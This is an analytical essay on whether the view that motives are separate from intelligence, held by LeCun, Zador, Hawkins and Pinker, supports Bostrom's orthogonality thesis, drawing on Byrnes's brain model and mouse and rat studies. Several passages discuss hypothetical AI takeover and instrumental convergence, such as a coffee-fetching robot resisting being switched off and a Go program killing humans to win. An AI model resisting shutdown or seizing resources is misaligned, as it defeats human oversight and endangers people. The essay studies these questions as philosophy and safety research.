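# Whether the separation of drives from intelligence supports the orthogonality thesis

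## What does the orthogonality thesis say, and why do some scientists think AI without drives would be safe?

The orthogonality thesis is, roughly, the claim that a highly intelligent agent could have a noble, trivial or monstrous ultimate goal, and that its intelligence alone would not rule out any of these. An agent, in this literature, is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, whether an animal, a person or a machine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and most later discussion starts from his wording.

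The orthogonality thesis matters mostly in arguments about advanced AI, where people who fear a machine takeover use it as a premise. Several prominent scientists who do not fear a takeover start from a claim that sounds similar, the separation claim, which holds that what makes a mind intelligent is distinct from what gives it motives. They say that evolution put both into the human brain, but engineers need to build only the intelligence. Whether the separation claim supports the orthogonality thesis, and how much of the scientists' reassurance still holds if it does, depends on exactly what each side asserts.

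### Bostrom's thesis and its target

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". He calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes meet at right angles, like those of a graph, and a point's position along one doesn't limit its position along the other.

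An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else, as when somebody saves money to buy a house. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is much narrower than the everyday meaning. Stuart Armstrong, who defended the thesis at greater length in *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, thought "intelligence" had too many connotations and preferred "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality".

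The narrow definition of intelligence answers some objections in advance. Bostrom uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. There might also be moral truths that move every fully rational being who grasps them. The thesis could survive that too, as long as a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Bostrom's reply to the suspicion that this wins the argument by definition is that we should look at skill at reaching goals, whatever we call it, if we want to know what a system would do. *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's reference article on the AI Alignment Forum, argues more bluntly that if a machine can build structures around stars,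 a definition of "intelligent" that excludes it doesn't make it any less powerful.

The orthogonality thesis was aimed at the hope that wisdom and benevolence will come with intelligence. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), people tend to think this because they like to picture intelligent humans that way. Bostrom traces the hope to a biased sample. Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to us about as different as two minds can be, but their brains are nearly identical, and they are close neighbours in the space of all possible minds. Even an intelligent alien would have evolved, so it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, injury or its offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these, and its one fundamental goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay or calculate the decimals of pi for ever. Bostrom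 concludes that we cannot "blithely assume" a superintelligence would share the values we associate with intellectual development, such as scientific curiosity, humility or concern for others.

He notes that a very simple system could not hold very complicated goals, because they take up memory, and that a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions rule out only a small share of the possible combinations of goals and intelligence. More important for what follows, he adds in a footnote that the thesis implies almost any combination is logically possible, but does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine a goal of one's choosing, even for people who knew how to build the intelligent part.

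### Three strengths of the claim

That footnote points to an ambiguity in the name "orthogonality thesis", which people use for claims of quite different strength. An argument that establishes the weakest claim may not support the stronger ones.

On the possibility reading, the thesis is that high intelligence can be combined with strange goals, so there could be a brilliant machine that counts sand for its own sake. This is the claim Bostrom states and mostly argues for. It is hard to deny, and it excludes only views on which intelligence forces an agent towards particular goals.

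On the no-extra-cost reading, such a machine is also no harder to build than one with any other goal, provided an intelligent agent could work towards that goal at all. To explain this, Yudkowsky imagines aliens offering us a fortune for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. We would remember to eat, research metallurgy, and plan for the long term. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has to answer the same questions about how to get them, so it should need no more complicated a mind than the paid human does. The claim would be false if, for example, the machine needed a blind spot to stop it noticing how pointless paperclips are, and the blind spot made it less intelligent. Yudkowsky's argument concerns the thinking an agent must do once it has its goal. It does not address the separate difficulty of how engineers would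 get the goal into the machine.

On the likelihood reading, capable systems with goals that people would not want are likely to arise in practice. Suppose a company trains a powerful system to run its warehouses and unintentionally ends up with one that pursues the number of boxes shipped as an end in itself. The possibility reading allows for such a system but includes no estimate of how likely it is. Yudkowsky explicitly describes orthogonality as a statement about the range of possible designs, and says that it implies nothing about which of them a human researcher would want to build.

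People do confuse the readings. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses those who worry about AI of defending the possibility reading when challenged and then reasoning as if they had established something much stronger. In one small poll reported in the post, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals; in another, with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. These samples are too small to show how common the confusion is, and a commenter may have influenced the answers. The post's logical point does not depend on the polls. Most developers do not want to build something that harms people, so if giving a machine decent motives proves about as easy as giving it any others, nearly every capable machine might be benign even though every bizarre pairing of intelligence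 and goals remained possible.

Bostrom goes further than saying that intelligence and goals can be combined freely. He adds that a machine that cares only about the decimals of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one with human-like values. As *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* remarks, this asserts a relationship between intelligence and goals, and an unwelcome one, because the goals that are easier to build in are not ours. The claim may well be true, but it needs its own evidence, because treating intelligence and goals as independent doesn't show which goals are easier to build in.

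### Drives, rewards and instrumental reasons

The scientists who think AI would be safe use terms from the study of brains and learning to make their argument. A few of these terms are needed here, and the example of a hungry rat in a maze illustrates most of them.

A drive is an innate tendency, such as hunger or fear, that makes some states attractive or aversive before the animal has learned anything about them. A world model is learned knowledge that predicts what will happen, including what would follow from an action. For example, after some days in a maze, a rat can predict that a left turn leads to the feeding corner.

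A reward function scores states or actions to determine which outcomes a learning system should favour. In a chess program, the programmer may write it in one line that gives one point for a win and none for a loss. In a rat, innate circuits that respond to food play a similar role. A learned value is the system's estimate of how good a state or plan is. Reward trains this estimate, but the estimate can differ from the current reward. For example, a rat may keep preferring the left-hand corridor for some time after the experimenter stops leaving food there.

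Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals give reasons for the same means. Bostrom pairs it with the orthogonality thesis, and the means he lists include staying operational, gaining resources, improving technology, becoming more intelligent and keeping one's present goals intact. People worry about the two theses in combination. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a modest version of this worry: if agents with most possible final goals tend to seek power, and if training a very capable system doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, then developers should not be extremely confident before deployment that their own system will be an exception.

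The word "drive" is ambiguous here. Stephen Omohundro, who pioneered work on convergent means, called them the "basic drives" of AI, meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody counteracts them. Bostrom dislikes the term because it suggests a psychological tug that willpower sometimes resists. He observes that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The scientists below deny that AI would have innate drives like hunger, but that leaves open whether it would have reasons like the ones people have for filing taxes.

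### The scientists' case

The best-known short version of this argument is *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a Scientific American article by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks then working at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, which has to come from elsewhere. In animals, the goal came from natural selection, which favoured survival and reproduction and made them instincts in even the simplest organisms. Intelligence helped our violent primate ancestors dominate others and so reproduce, which is why we associate it with dominance. AI systems never went through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador conclude that they had no occasion to evolve a survival instinct and that their intelligence is "decoupled"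 from survival.

LeCun and Zador support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males frequently fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. They infer that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. They give no measurements for any of this, and the remark about people is little more than an aphorism. The elephants are the strongest example, because males and females of the same species presumably have similar intelligence but differ greatly in how hard they compete for rank. This is decent evidence that intelligence alone does not produce a desire for dominance.

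Jeff Hawkins reaches a similar conclusion in *A Thousand Brains* (2021) from a theory of the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain. He regards the neocortex as the organ of intelligence and thinks it learns a model of the world. He compares this model to a map. People can use a map to do good or harm, but "a map has no motivations on its own". In his view, motives come from older parts of the brain.

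Hawkins illustrates the division of labour with a search for food. The older areas of the brain register hunger, while the neocortex holds the knowledge that there was food in two places, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live. The older areas associate tigers with danger, and when the plan to cross the field comes up, they release stress hormones and signalling chemicals that stop it. On this account, a machine that copied only the neocortex would know where the food was but would have no desire to get it and no fear of the tigers. Hawkins says we would have to "go out of our way to design in motivations".

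Hawkins wants machines to have goals. He points out that nobody would send a team of construction robots to Mars only to find them lying about in the sun. He thinks a useful machine will have the goals its makers gave it, along with safety features, much as a car will brake for an obstacle even while the driver's foot is on the accelerator.

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has made the argument at least twice, in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, and in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). He writes that fear of a robot uprising rests on "a confusion of intelligence with motivation", of beliefs with desires and of inferences with goals. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and calls the goals themselves "extraneous to the intelligence". In *Homo sapiens*,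 he argues, reasoning happens to come with a desire to dominate rivals and amass resources because natural selection is competitive. In his view, people who assume that every intelligent system must share this desire mistake a circuit in one primate's limbic brain (the areas textbooks associate with emotion) for the nature of intelligence.

In the earlier of the two pieces, Pinker suggests that a designed system could just as easily think like the shmoos of Al Capp's comic strip *Li'l Abner*, blobby altruists who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for hungry humans.

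### What follows from separate drives

None of these authors worries about a machine takeover, but the separation claim supports some of the conclusions they draw along the way more strongly than others.

The separation of drives from intelligence most directly supports the conclusion that AI will have no drive for dominance by default. If such drives come from natural selection, and engineers neither imitate natural selection nor put the drives in by hand, then a machine has no obvious source for them. Pinker claims only that no law of complex systems makes intelligent agents turn into megalomaniacs, so some of them still could.

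LeCun and Zador go beyond the claim that drives are separate from intelligence when they write that intelligence in AI "can serve whatever goals we set for it". They cite as an example Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being. The separation does suggest that an AI's design leaves its goals open, but engineers may still be unable to specify the goal they mean, and the machine may not end up with the goal they specify. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a record of the public exchange that followed the article, Zador conceded that value alignment, the task of getting a machine's goals to match what people want, is "not a solved problem". LeCun agreed that good objectives are hard to design, but he expected designing them to be easier for machines than for people because engineers can alter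 a machine's objective directly, whereas society has to shape human ones through schooling and law.

The last conclusion, that a takeover is unlikely, needs still more support, and most of the reasons LeCun, Hawkins and Pinker give for it are not about the brain. LeCun argues in the same exchange that builders would have to be very foolish to omit safeguards from the objective, that they can add new safeguards when something goes wrong, and that a second machine built solely to stop a rogue one would win. Hawkins thinks it improbable that a machine would accept a first request and then ignore every later one, or that it could gain control of enough of the world's communications, production and transport to resist us. Pinker relies on the safety culture of modern engineering and on the helplessness of any AI that lacks human cooperation. He also cited the narrowness of AI systems at the time,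 a point that has weakened considerably since. Whether good or bad, these reasons concern engineering practice and institutions, so a reader could accept or reject them regardless of what they think of the claims about the neocortex.

Pinker has one more argument, which fits awkwardly with the rest. He dismisses the scenario of a machine that turns the world into paperclips because he considers balancing conflicting goals and grasping what a speaker meant to be part of intelligence. A very intelligent machine would presumably be good at both. But if goals really are extraneous to intelligence, a machine could understand what somebody wants without having any motive to provide it.

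The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued against LeCun and Zador in the 2019 exchange, but he did not dispute that intelligence and the urge to dominate are separate. He told them that whether to put such emotions into a machine was beside the point, since a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee already has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Yoshua Bengio, like LeCun a pioneer of neural networks, thought the disagreement came down to whether people can handle misaligned goals.

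Some scientists argue that AI would be safe because intelligence is separate from drives, but people who fear AI already accept that premise. Bostrom writes that a search for good plans can go on "in the service of any goal", and without the words "we set for it", LeCun and Zador's sentence is hard to tell apart from his. Pinker allows that a designer could build the shmoo, an ingenious machine bent on barbecuing itself, because goals are no part of intelligence. An ingenious machine bent on making paperclips is an equally odd pairing of talent and purpose, and he has so far given no reason why a designer could not build it. Yudkowsky takes orthogonality to mean both that people can build a nice AI and that, if they botch it, the AI will not decide to be nice on its own. One could avoid the orthogonality thesis by rejecting the premise, as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) does on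 the ground that values are part of evolved intelligence throughout. LeCun, Zador, Hawkins and Pinker cannot do so without giving up their original argument.

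## How does separating drives from intelligence lead to the orthogonality thesis?

LeCun, Zador, Hawkins and Pinker hold that intelligence and motives are distinct, so it is fair to ask whether they have already conceded the orthogonality thesis. If evolution attached our motives to a general learner, then somebody could presumably attach different ones and get an equally clever machine with a very different purpose. Call this inference the reversal argument, because it takes a premise that usually serves to calm fears about AI and turns it into support for a thesis that worried people rely on. It has three premises and a conclusion:

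1. Motivation comes from a component distinct from the general learning machinery.
2. That component could vary widely, and the agent's final goals would vary with it.
3. Varying it leaves the agent's capability intact.
4. So almost any final goal can go with almost any level of capability.

If all three premises are true, and "widely" means something close to "without limit", the conclusion follows. It amounts to the possibility reading of the orthogonality thesis, since it is only a claim that such pairings can exist.

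### What the separation claim leaves unproved

The separation claim supplies only the first premise. Two parts can be separate without working well in every combination. In the human heart, for example, a small patch of tissue sets the rhythm and separate muscle does the pumping, but at 300 beats a minute the muscle would move very little blood. Nobody could work this out just from knowing that the two parts are distinct. Similarly, a separate part of the brain might supply motives, yet only a handful of motives might allow the rest of the brain to become intelligent.

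The premise that motives could vary widely therefore needs its own support, including for the step from drives to final goals. In an animal, the separate component supplies drives, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about final goals. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, warns against confusing the two. He writes that an explicit goal, such as getting out of debt, comes from a complicated interplay between innate drives and what a person has learned. An engineer might thus be free to write any reward function and still not know which goals would result. This ignorance doesn't matter for the possibility reading, as long as nearly every goal would result from some combination of reward and experience.

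The premise that capability stays intact is ambiguous too. It could mean that systems with different initial motives can become equally capable, or that a trained system keeps its abilities when someone gives it a new goal. The orthogonality thesis requires only that equally capable systems with different goals could exist, so it can be true even if trained systems lose much of their ability when their goals change.

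The stronger readings of the thesis need more support than the separation of drives from intelligence provides. If a machine with a peculiar goal could become as capable as any other, but only after ten times as much training, the no-extra-cost reading would be false even though the possibility reading would still be true. The likelihood reading also depends on which motives people will install, and the layout of the brain is poor evidence for that.

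### Where the premises appear in print

Byrnes comes close to stating the whole argument. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which is largely innate and sends reward signals to the rest. He suggests that human and squirrel cortexes learn different things because their broadly similar learning algorithms receive different rewards, perhaps for high social status in humans and for burying nuts in squirrels. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay on his theory, gives the first two premises nearly side by side, saying that a learning machine "can learn almost anything" and that the steering subsystem determines what it has to learn.

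Byrnes is most emphatic that motives could vary widely. He expects programmers of artificial general intelligence (AI about as flexible as a competent human) to invent drives that no animal has had, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance or to design a better solar cell. *Response to Blake Richards* illustrates this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for learning board games. AlphaZero learns chess with one reward function, and Byrnes says that with a different one it would learn suicide chess, in which players try to lose their pieces, and would pursue this opposite goal with superhuman skill. The example is a good one because the two games need much the same kind of calculation, but it is narrow because both goals concern the same few pieces on the same board.

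A commenter on that post objected that whether a system is dangerous depends much more on its architecture than on its reward, and that for any reward function, one could design an agent that scores well on it and also destroys the world. Byrnes agreed that nobody can tell what an agent will do from its reward function alone, but replied that he had already specified the learning algorithms as ones like those in the cortex and neighbouring brain regions. The reply is fair, but it means that the second premise is about a reward component together with a particular kind of learner, because the same reward might produce a different goal in a different learner.

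Byrnes cites human examples to support the claim that capability would survive. He has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths very well, and reports that they understood science and language and carried out elaborate plans, although their social instincts were very unlike most people's. He also cites people with autism, people with schizophrenia, and a patient whom researchers call SM, who has no amygdala and hardly any negative social emotions. All of them have general intelligence, and he finds it "very hard to believe that any aspect of social instincts is essential" to it.

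The evidence is suggestive but narrower than the premise. Byrnes thinks the sociopaths had some social instincts, since they were more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes a similar point about psychopaths: moral and social instincts vary a great deal between people, but its author knows of nobody who lacks them entirely. Each of these people lacks a few ordinary drives or has them in an unusual form, but none has an alien drive in place of the human set. Byrnes also allows an exception to the premise, because he thinks a few drives, probably including curiosity, are necessary for a learner to become intelligent.

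Byrnes concludes that brain-like AI will have radically nonhuman and dangerous motives by default. This is a version of the likelihood reading, so it is bolder than the orthogonality thesis, but it covers only one family of machines, not all possible minds. His argument also assumes that researchers want impressive results, that simple rewards like a bank balance will produce them for a while, and that nobody yet knows how to write the code for altruism. A reader could therefore accept everything Byrnes believes about the brain and still reject his forecast by disagreeing with him about researchers.

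### One world model and three goals

In a simple example where all three premises are true, a machine must choose among three plans for a piece of land. Its world model predicts how many paperclips and how many trees each plan will produce. Its goal consists of two weights, one for paperclips and one for trees. The machine scores each plan by multiplying each predicted number by the matching weight and adding the results, then carries out the plan with the highest score.

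| Plan | Predicted (paperclips, trees) | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (0, 1) | Score with weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | (0, 10) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C | (6, 6) | 6 | 6 | 12 |

A machine that cares only about paperclips chooses plan A, one that cares only about trees chooses plan B, and one that cares equally about both chooses plan C. Other weights express other goals. A machine with weights (−1, 0) wants as few paperclips as possible and chooses B. One that values a tree at half a paperclip chooses A, which beats C by 10 to 9. C wins only when the weight on trees is between two-thirds and one and a half times the weight on paperclips.

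The predictions and the arithmetic are equally accurate in every case. The weights are a separate component that can take any values, and changing them doesn't make the machine worse at finding the best of its three plans. Reinforcement-learning researchers use nearly the same arithmetic in a method called successor features.

Now suppose that the landowner cares about the frogs in a pond, but the model includes nothing about frogs. No setting of the weights will make the machine pursue the frogs' survival, because its choice depends only on the weights and the six predicted numbers, which are the same whether the frogs live or die. For example, the weights (0, 1) select plan B, which may happen to leave the pond alone. But if plan B drained the pond, the model would still predict no paperclips and ten trees, and the machine would still choose B. Adding a third weight for frogs would not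 help, because the model has no prediction about frogs to multiply by that weight.

Even in a perfectly modular machine, the goals one can install depend on what the world model represents. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a blog post about machine learning, argues that this limit matters in practice. It describes the orthogonality thesis as the view that a system's goals and its core intelligence "can be cleanly factored apart", ideally in a system whose world model, planner and reward function are all interchangeable. Many real systems don't have such interchangeable parts. A network trained from start to finish on a single reward, as in the original deep Q-learning work on video games, learns what matters for that reward and ignores the rest, including information that another goal would need. To be ready for any goal, a system would have to learn and store a huge amount of information that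 its current goal doesn't need. The post concludes that full separation takes too many resources to expect by default.

This is a good objection to the idea that a finished system will accept any goal we like, but a much weaker one to the orthogonality thesis, as several commenters pointed out under the post. The post itself distinguishes between designing a system for any goal and switching a running system between goals. Only switching requires the extra resources the post describes. The owner of the pond can commission a second machine whose model includes frogs and leaves out paperclips, and that machine need not take more resources than the first. Even the claim that a different goal requires no extra resources survives the objection, because it compares machines that each know what their own goal requires, not what every possible goal would require.

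The breadth of a system's world model also affects which goals it can pursue. One commenter observed that foundation models, which are large networks trained on enormous amounts of text and other data, can pursue almost any goal a human would plausibly have. A network trained on most of what people have written has a world model that includes frogs, for example.

### Does "intelligence" change its meaning on the way?

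Hawkins uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to learn a model of the world, while Bostrom uses it to mean skill at planning and reaching goals. An argument from Hawkins's claim to Bostrom's thesis therefore risks equivocation, a fallacy in which the conclusion seems to follow only because a word has changed meaning.

Bostrom's kind of intelligence includes substantially more than Hawkins's. In the example of the three plans, Hawkins's kind is only the column of predictions, while Bostrom's also includes the ability to come up with plans, score them and choose one. Without that ability, even a perfect model of the world achieves nothing. So even if the predictions contain no motives, that doesn't show whether the rest of the machine would work equally well for every goal.

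The argument is incomplete without the premise that the planning machinery is as neutral between goals as the world model is. This is obviously true in the example, where the machine only has to multiply, add and pick the largest number, but it is less obvious in a brain. A real agent cannot score every possible plan, so it must learn which ones are worth considering, and its drives may affect how well it learns this. If hunger and curiosity help teach an animal to plan, then its planning skill is less separate from its motivation than its world model is.

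The other scientists' arguments don't need this repair, because Pinker, LeCun and Zador all define intelligence by its use in pursuing goals, much as Bostrom does. So when Pinker calls goals "extraneous" to intelligence, he is saying that the skill of reaching goals is distinct from the goals themselves. The reversal argument is therefore stronger against Pinker than against Hawkins, although Hawkins offers much more detail about the brain.

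### Müller and Cannon's charge

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a related objection to the argument that AI might cause human extinction. In their reconstruction, the standard argument combines the orthogonality thesis with what they call the singularity claim, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The singularity claim concerns general intelligence, which is like ours but greater, and includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. The argument is therefore invalid unless "intelligence" has the same meaning in both premises, in which case, they argue, at least one premise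 is false.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and she may decide to lose the battle to win the war. They think that a chess computer which seized the world's electricity to improve its play would have to think more like the general, since it would have to look beyond the board. They ask why a system that can do this would never consider whether chess matters.

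Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who fear AI suppose that it could work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon argue that these people must also suppose it could not work out that it is responsible for its actions, that stabbing somebody hurts and should therefore be avoided, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. The line between the thoughts it can and can't have seems arbitrary.

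Limiting what an intelligent agent can understand would be arbitrary, but a defender of the orthogonality thesis does not have to do so. A superb planner would know that stabbing hurts, because it would need to predict how people react. The defender claims only that this knowledge need not motivate it. The general is also a weaker example than she seems, because she gives up the battle in order to win the war, which changes her means but not her end. Müller and Cannon need a general who stops wanting to win after thinking about it. They rightly point out that people sometimes change their aims that deeply, but whether a machine would do so depends on what motivates it when it reflects.

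Müller and Cannon's main charge does not apply to the reversal argument. The argument stops at the orthogonality thesis and does not use the singularity claim, so it has no second premise in which "intelligence" could have a different meaning. Müller and Cannon even accept its conclusion in the instrumental sense that Bostrom intends. Their charge applies if someone combines that conclusion with claims about machines escaping human control.

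The premise that capability stays intact is harder to defend if "capability" includes the capacity to criticise one's own goals. A very capable system might then discard whatever goal its makers had given it, and some pairings of goals and capability would not last. People who accept the separation claim can answer that reflection relies on motives one already has. A woman reconsidering her career weighs it against other things she cares about, such as her children or her health. If all motives come from the separate component, so do the standards a machine applies when it reflects, and a machine that cares only about paperclips has nothing to weigh that goal against.

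Müller and Cannon consider two ways of defending the standard case that resemble this answer. The first is relativist and holds that no goal is better than any other, so reflection has nothing to discover. The answer above does not require relativism, because it allows that there may be a truth about which goals are best and that the machine may know it. In the second, an AI understands that its goals are wrong but lacks the motivation to change them. Müller and Cannon question whether moral insight is possible without moral motivation. They also suggest that such a system might lack motivation altogether, and ask whether it would then be dangerous. That suggestion seems mistaken, since a machine with no moral motives can still be strongly motivated to make paperclips. A better question, and a long-standing one in philosophy, is whether knowing that something is wrong must motivate an agent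 at all.

### Reaching the thesis without the brain

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom uses this to block the objection that any sufficiently intelligent agent would arrive at certain beliefs, such as that suffering is bad, and that these beliefs would necessarily give it certain motives. If Hume is right, the second step fails, because the agent could believe that suffering is bad and not care.

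Hume's view also separates motives from intelligence, but it distinguishes two kinds of mental state, beliefs and desires, rather than parts of the brain. It could be true of a creature that used the same cells for both, and false of one with separate parts for learning and drives, if beliefs learned by its cortex could move it to act without help from the parts that supply its drives. Showing that the brain has separate components for learning and reward would therefore not be enough to settle the disagreement about Hume.

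*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that Hume's claim is "far from settled", and that many people believe their own intelligence has led them to particular moral beliefs. That is true, but the post treats the claim as the gap between "is" and "ought", which concerns what one can validly infer from facts. Bostrom relies on a different claim, about what gets an agent to act. Even if a machine correctly inferred that it ought to stop, it could still carry on.

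Bostrom says that the orthogonality thesis does not depend on Hume, and that it could be true in three ways even if some beliefs motivate on their own. The agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation from its beliefs. It might become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring the motivating beliefs. Or engineers might build something so alien that it had no clear equivalent of beliefs and desires, but still pursued whatever goal they gave it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that these arguments all have the form "one could believe X", where X may well be false. This objection is right about the likelihood reading, because none of the three suggestions shows what real systems will be like. The possibility reading requires only that one of the three kinds of agent could exist. The first is the easiest to accept, since most of us have known somebody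 who sincerely believed he should stop doing something but had a stronger desire to continue.

Armstrong defends the thesis differently. According to the same post, he argues that anyone who denies it must accept several awkward claims, including that nobody could build a general-purpose planner or put a superintelligent machine's planning ability to another use. The post replies that this refutes only the extreme view that all superintelligent machines must end up with one of a few goals. This reply also doesn't challenge the thesis as a claim about what is possible. Neither Armstrong's argument nor Yudkowsky's argument about aliens who pay for paperclips mentions the brain.

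The orthogonality thesis could therefore be true even if the brain were not modular. If drives and learning were so entangled in every animal that nobody could change one without damaging the other, there could still be many such entangled minds, all equally intelligent and each with a different goal. AlphaZero would probably be a small example of this. After separate training runs on chess and suicide chess, the two networks might play equally well, though nobody could expect to transfer the goal from one to the other. A modular brain would not guarantee the thesis either, because the learning machinery might work with only a few kinds of motive.

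Neuroscience can at most provide supporting evidence for the orthogonality thesis. If similar learning machinery does work with the different drives of humans, squirrels and beavers, that is some reason to think it would work with other drives. But these animals are a small sample for a conclusion about almost any final goal. Their drives all helped their ancestors survive and breed, and the animals differ in intelligence as well as in what they want. A good planner with an interchangeable objective would be more direct evidence for the thesis than any brain scan.

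## Does the brain keep its drives apart from its intelligence?

The first premise of the reversal argument is that motivation comes from a component distinct from the general learning machinery. Hawkins holds the simplest anatomical version of this premise. He divides the brain into a new part, the neocortex, and an old part, which is everything else. In his view, vision, language, music and engineering all depend mainly on the neocortex. He describes a crocodile's brain as roughly equivalent to ours but without a proper neocortex. A crocodile can navigate and care for its young, but it is far less intelligent than a human.

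Hawkins also thinks that the neocortex runs much the same learning procedure everywhere. Its circuits look alike in the regions that handle sight, touch and language, and blind people use their visual cortex for other purposes. The human neocortex expanded within a few million years, which was enough time for one circuit to be copied many times but probably not for many new ones to evolve. People can also learn to write computer programs and make ice cream, which humans didn't evolve to do. Hawkins allows that some regions have more of certain cells, or even an extra type of cell, so the uniformity is only approximate. But if he is broadly right, the neocortex probably doesn't contain a built-in desire for food or status, because it isn't specialized for any subject.

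### Why "old" and "new" are the wrong labels

Many neuroscientists object to this way of dividing the brain. In a 2020 article, *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen reject the popular idea that evolution built the human brain in layers, with a reptile's instincts at the core, a mammal's emotions around them and human reason on the outside. They point out that all vertebrates have versions of the same main brain divisions, which each lineage has modified in its own way.

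The neocortex is the mammalian form of the pallium, a structure that crocodiles and birds also have. A crow has no neocortex, but it has a large pallium and is very good at solving problems. The human cerebellum and thalamus, which are supposedly old, grew along with the neocortex. Thinking also depends on the thalamus, which passes signals to the neocortex, on the hippocampus, which helps form memories, and on several other structures that Hawkins would call old.

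These points refute the labels but are much weaker evidence against the separation claim. Even if every part of the brain were the same age, one part might still supply the goals while another learned how to reach them. To test the premise, we need to divide the brain by what its parts do.

### Byrnes's line between learned and innate

Byrnes accepts the criticisms of Hawkins's anatomy but thinks Hawkins is right in spirit. He divides the brain into learning and steering subsystems according to whether each part has to learn its job. The parts of the learning subsystem are of little use to a newborn animal and become more useful with experience. They include the cortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala, most of the cerebellum, parts of the thalamus, and the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain that helps select actions. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus, a small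 region at the base of the brain that regulates such things as hunger and body temperature, and the brainstem below it. Asterisk's essay on his theory adds contributions to this subsystem from the pallidum, which is next to the striatum.

The two subsystems are equally old. Byrnes thinks that even the earliest vertebrates had a simple learning subsystem, which helped them remember where to find food. The human version is just much larger and more sophisticated.

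Byrnes's division also differs from the one between thought and emotion. Textbooks usually count the amygdala among the emotional parts of the brain, but Byrnes puts it in the learning subsystem because much of what it does is learned. A child bitten by a dog may become afraid of dogs, although no gene could have specified that particular dog. Pinker, by contrast, traces the desire to dominate to a circuit in the limbic brain, a traditional grouping that includes the amygdala and the hypothalamus. On Byrnes's account, this grouping mixes learned reactions with the innate circuits that train them.

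The steering subsystem also does some things that look like cognition. It has its own visual system in the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that, according to Asterisk, quickly detects movement, faces and threats without having to learn what they look like. An animal can thus react to a looming shape before its cortex has identified it. The innate circuits can also change a little during life, though far less than the cortex. Byrnes therefore claims only a partial separation of knowing from wanting, in which one set of circuits learns almost everything from scratch and another, which learns very little, determines what counts as good or bad before any learning has taken place.

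### Turning a drive on

One way to test this is to turn on a drive directly and see whether the animal's behaviour changes without any new learning. Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson did this with hunger in a 2011 study, *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training*. AGRP neurons are a small group of cells in the hypothalamus that are normally active when an animal needs food. The experimenters made these cells light-sensitive in mice and switched them on through an optical fibre. Well-fed mice began to eat within minutes, and they ate more when the light activated more of the cells.

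The mice already knew how to eat, so the cells only had to motivate them to do it. The experiment is good evidence that a small innate population of cells can start the pursuit of a goal, although eating is one of the simplest goals an animal has.

Play is a more social example. In *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats* (1994), Jaak Panksepp and colleagues reported that rats whose cortex they had removed shortly after birth still engaged in rough-and-tumble play when they were older, although they pinned one another less often than intact rats do. The cortex evidently helps rats play well, but they can want to play without it, which is evidence against the idea that the cortex generates all social motives.

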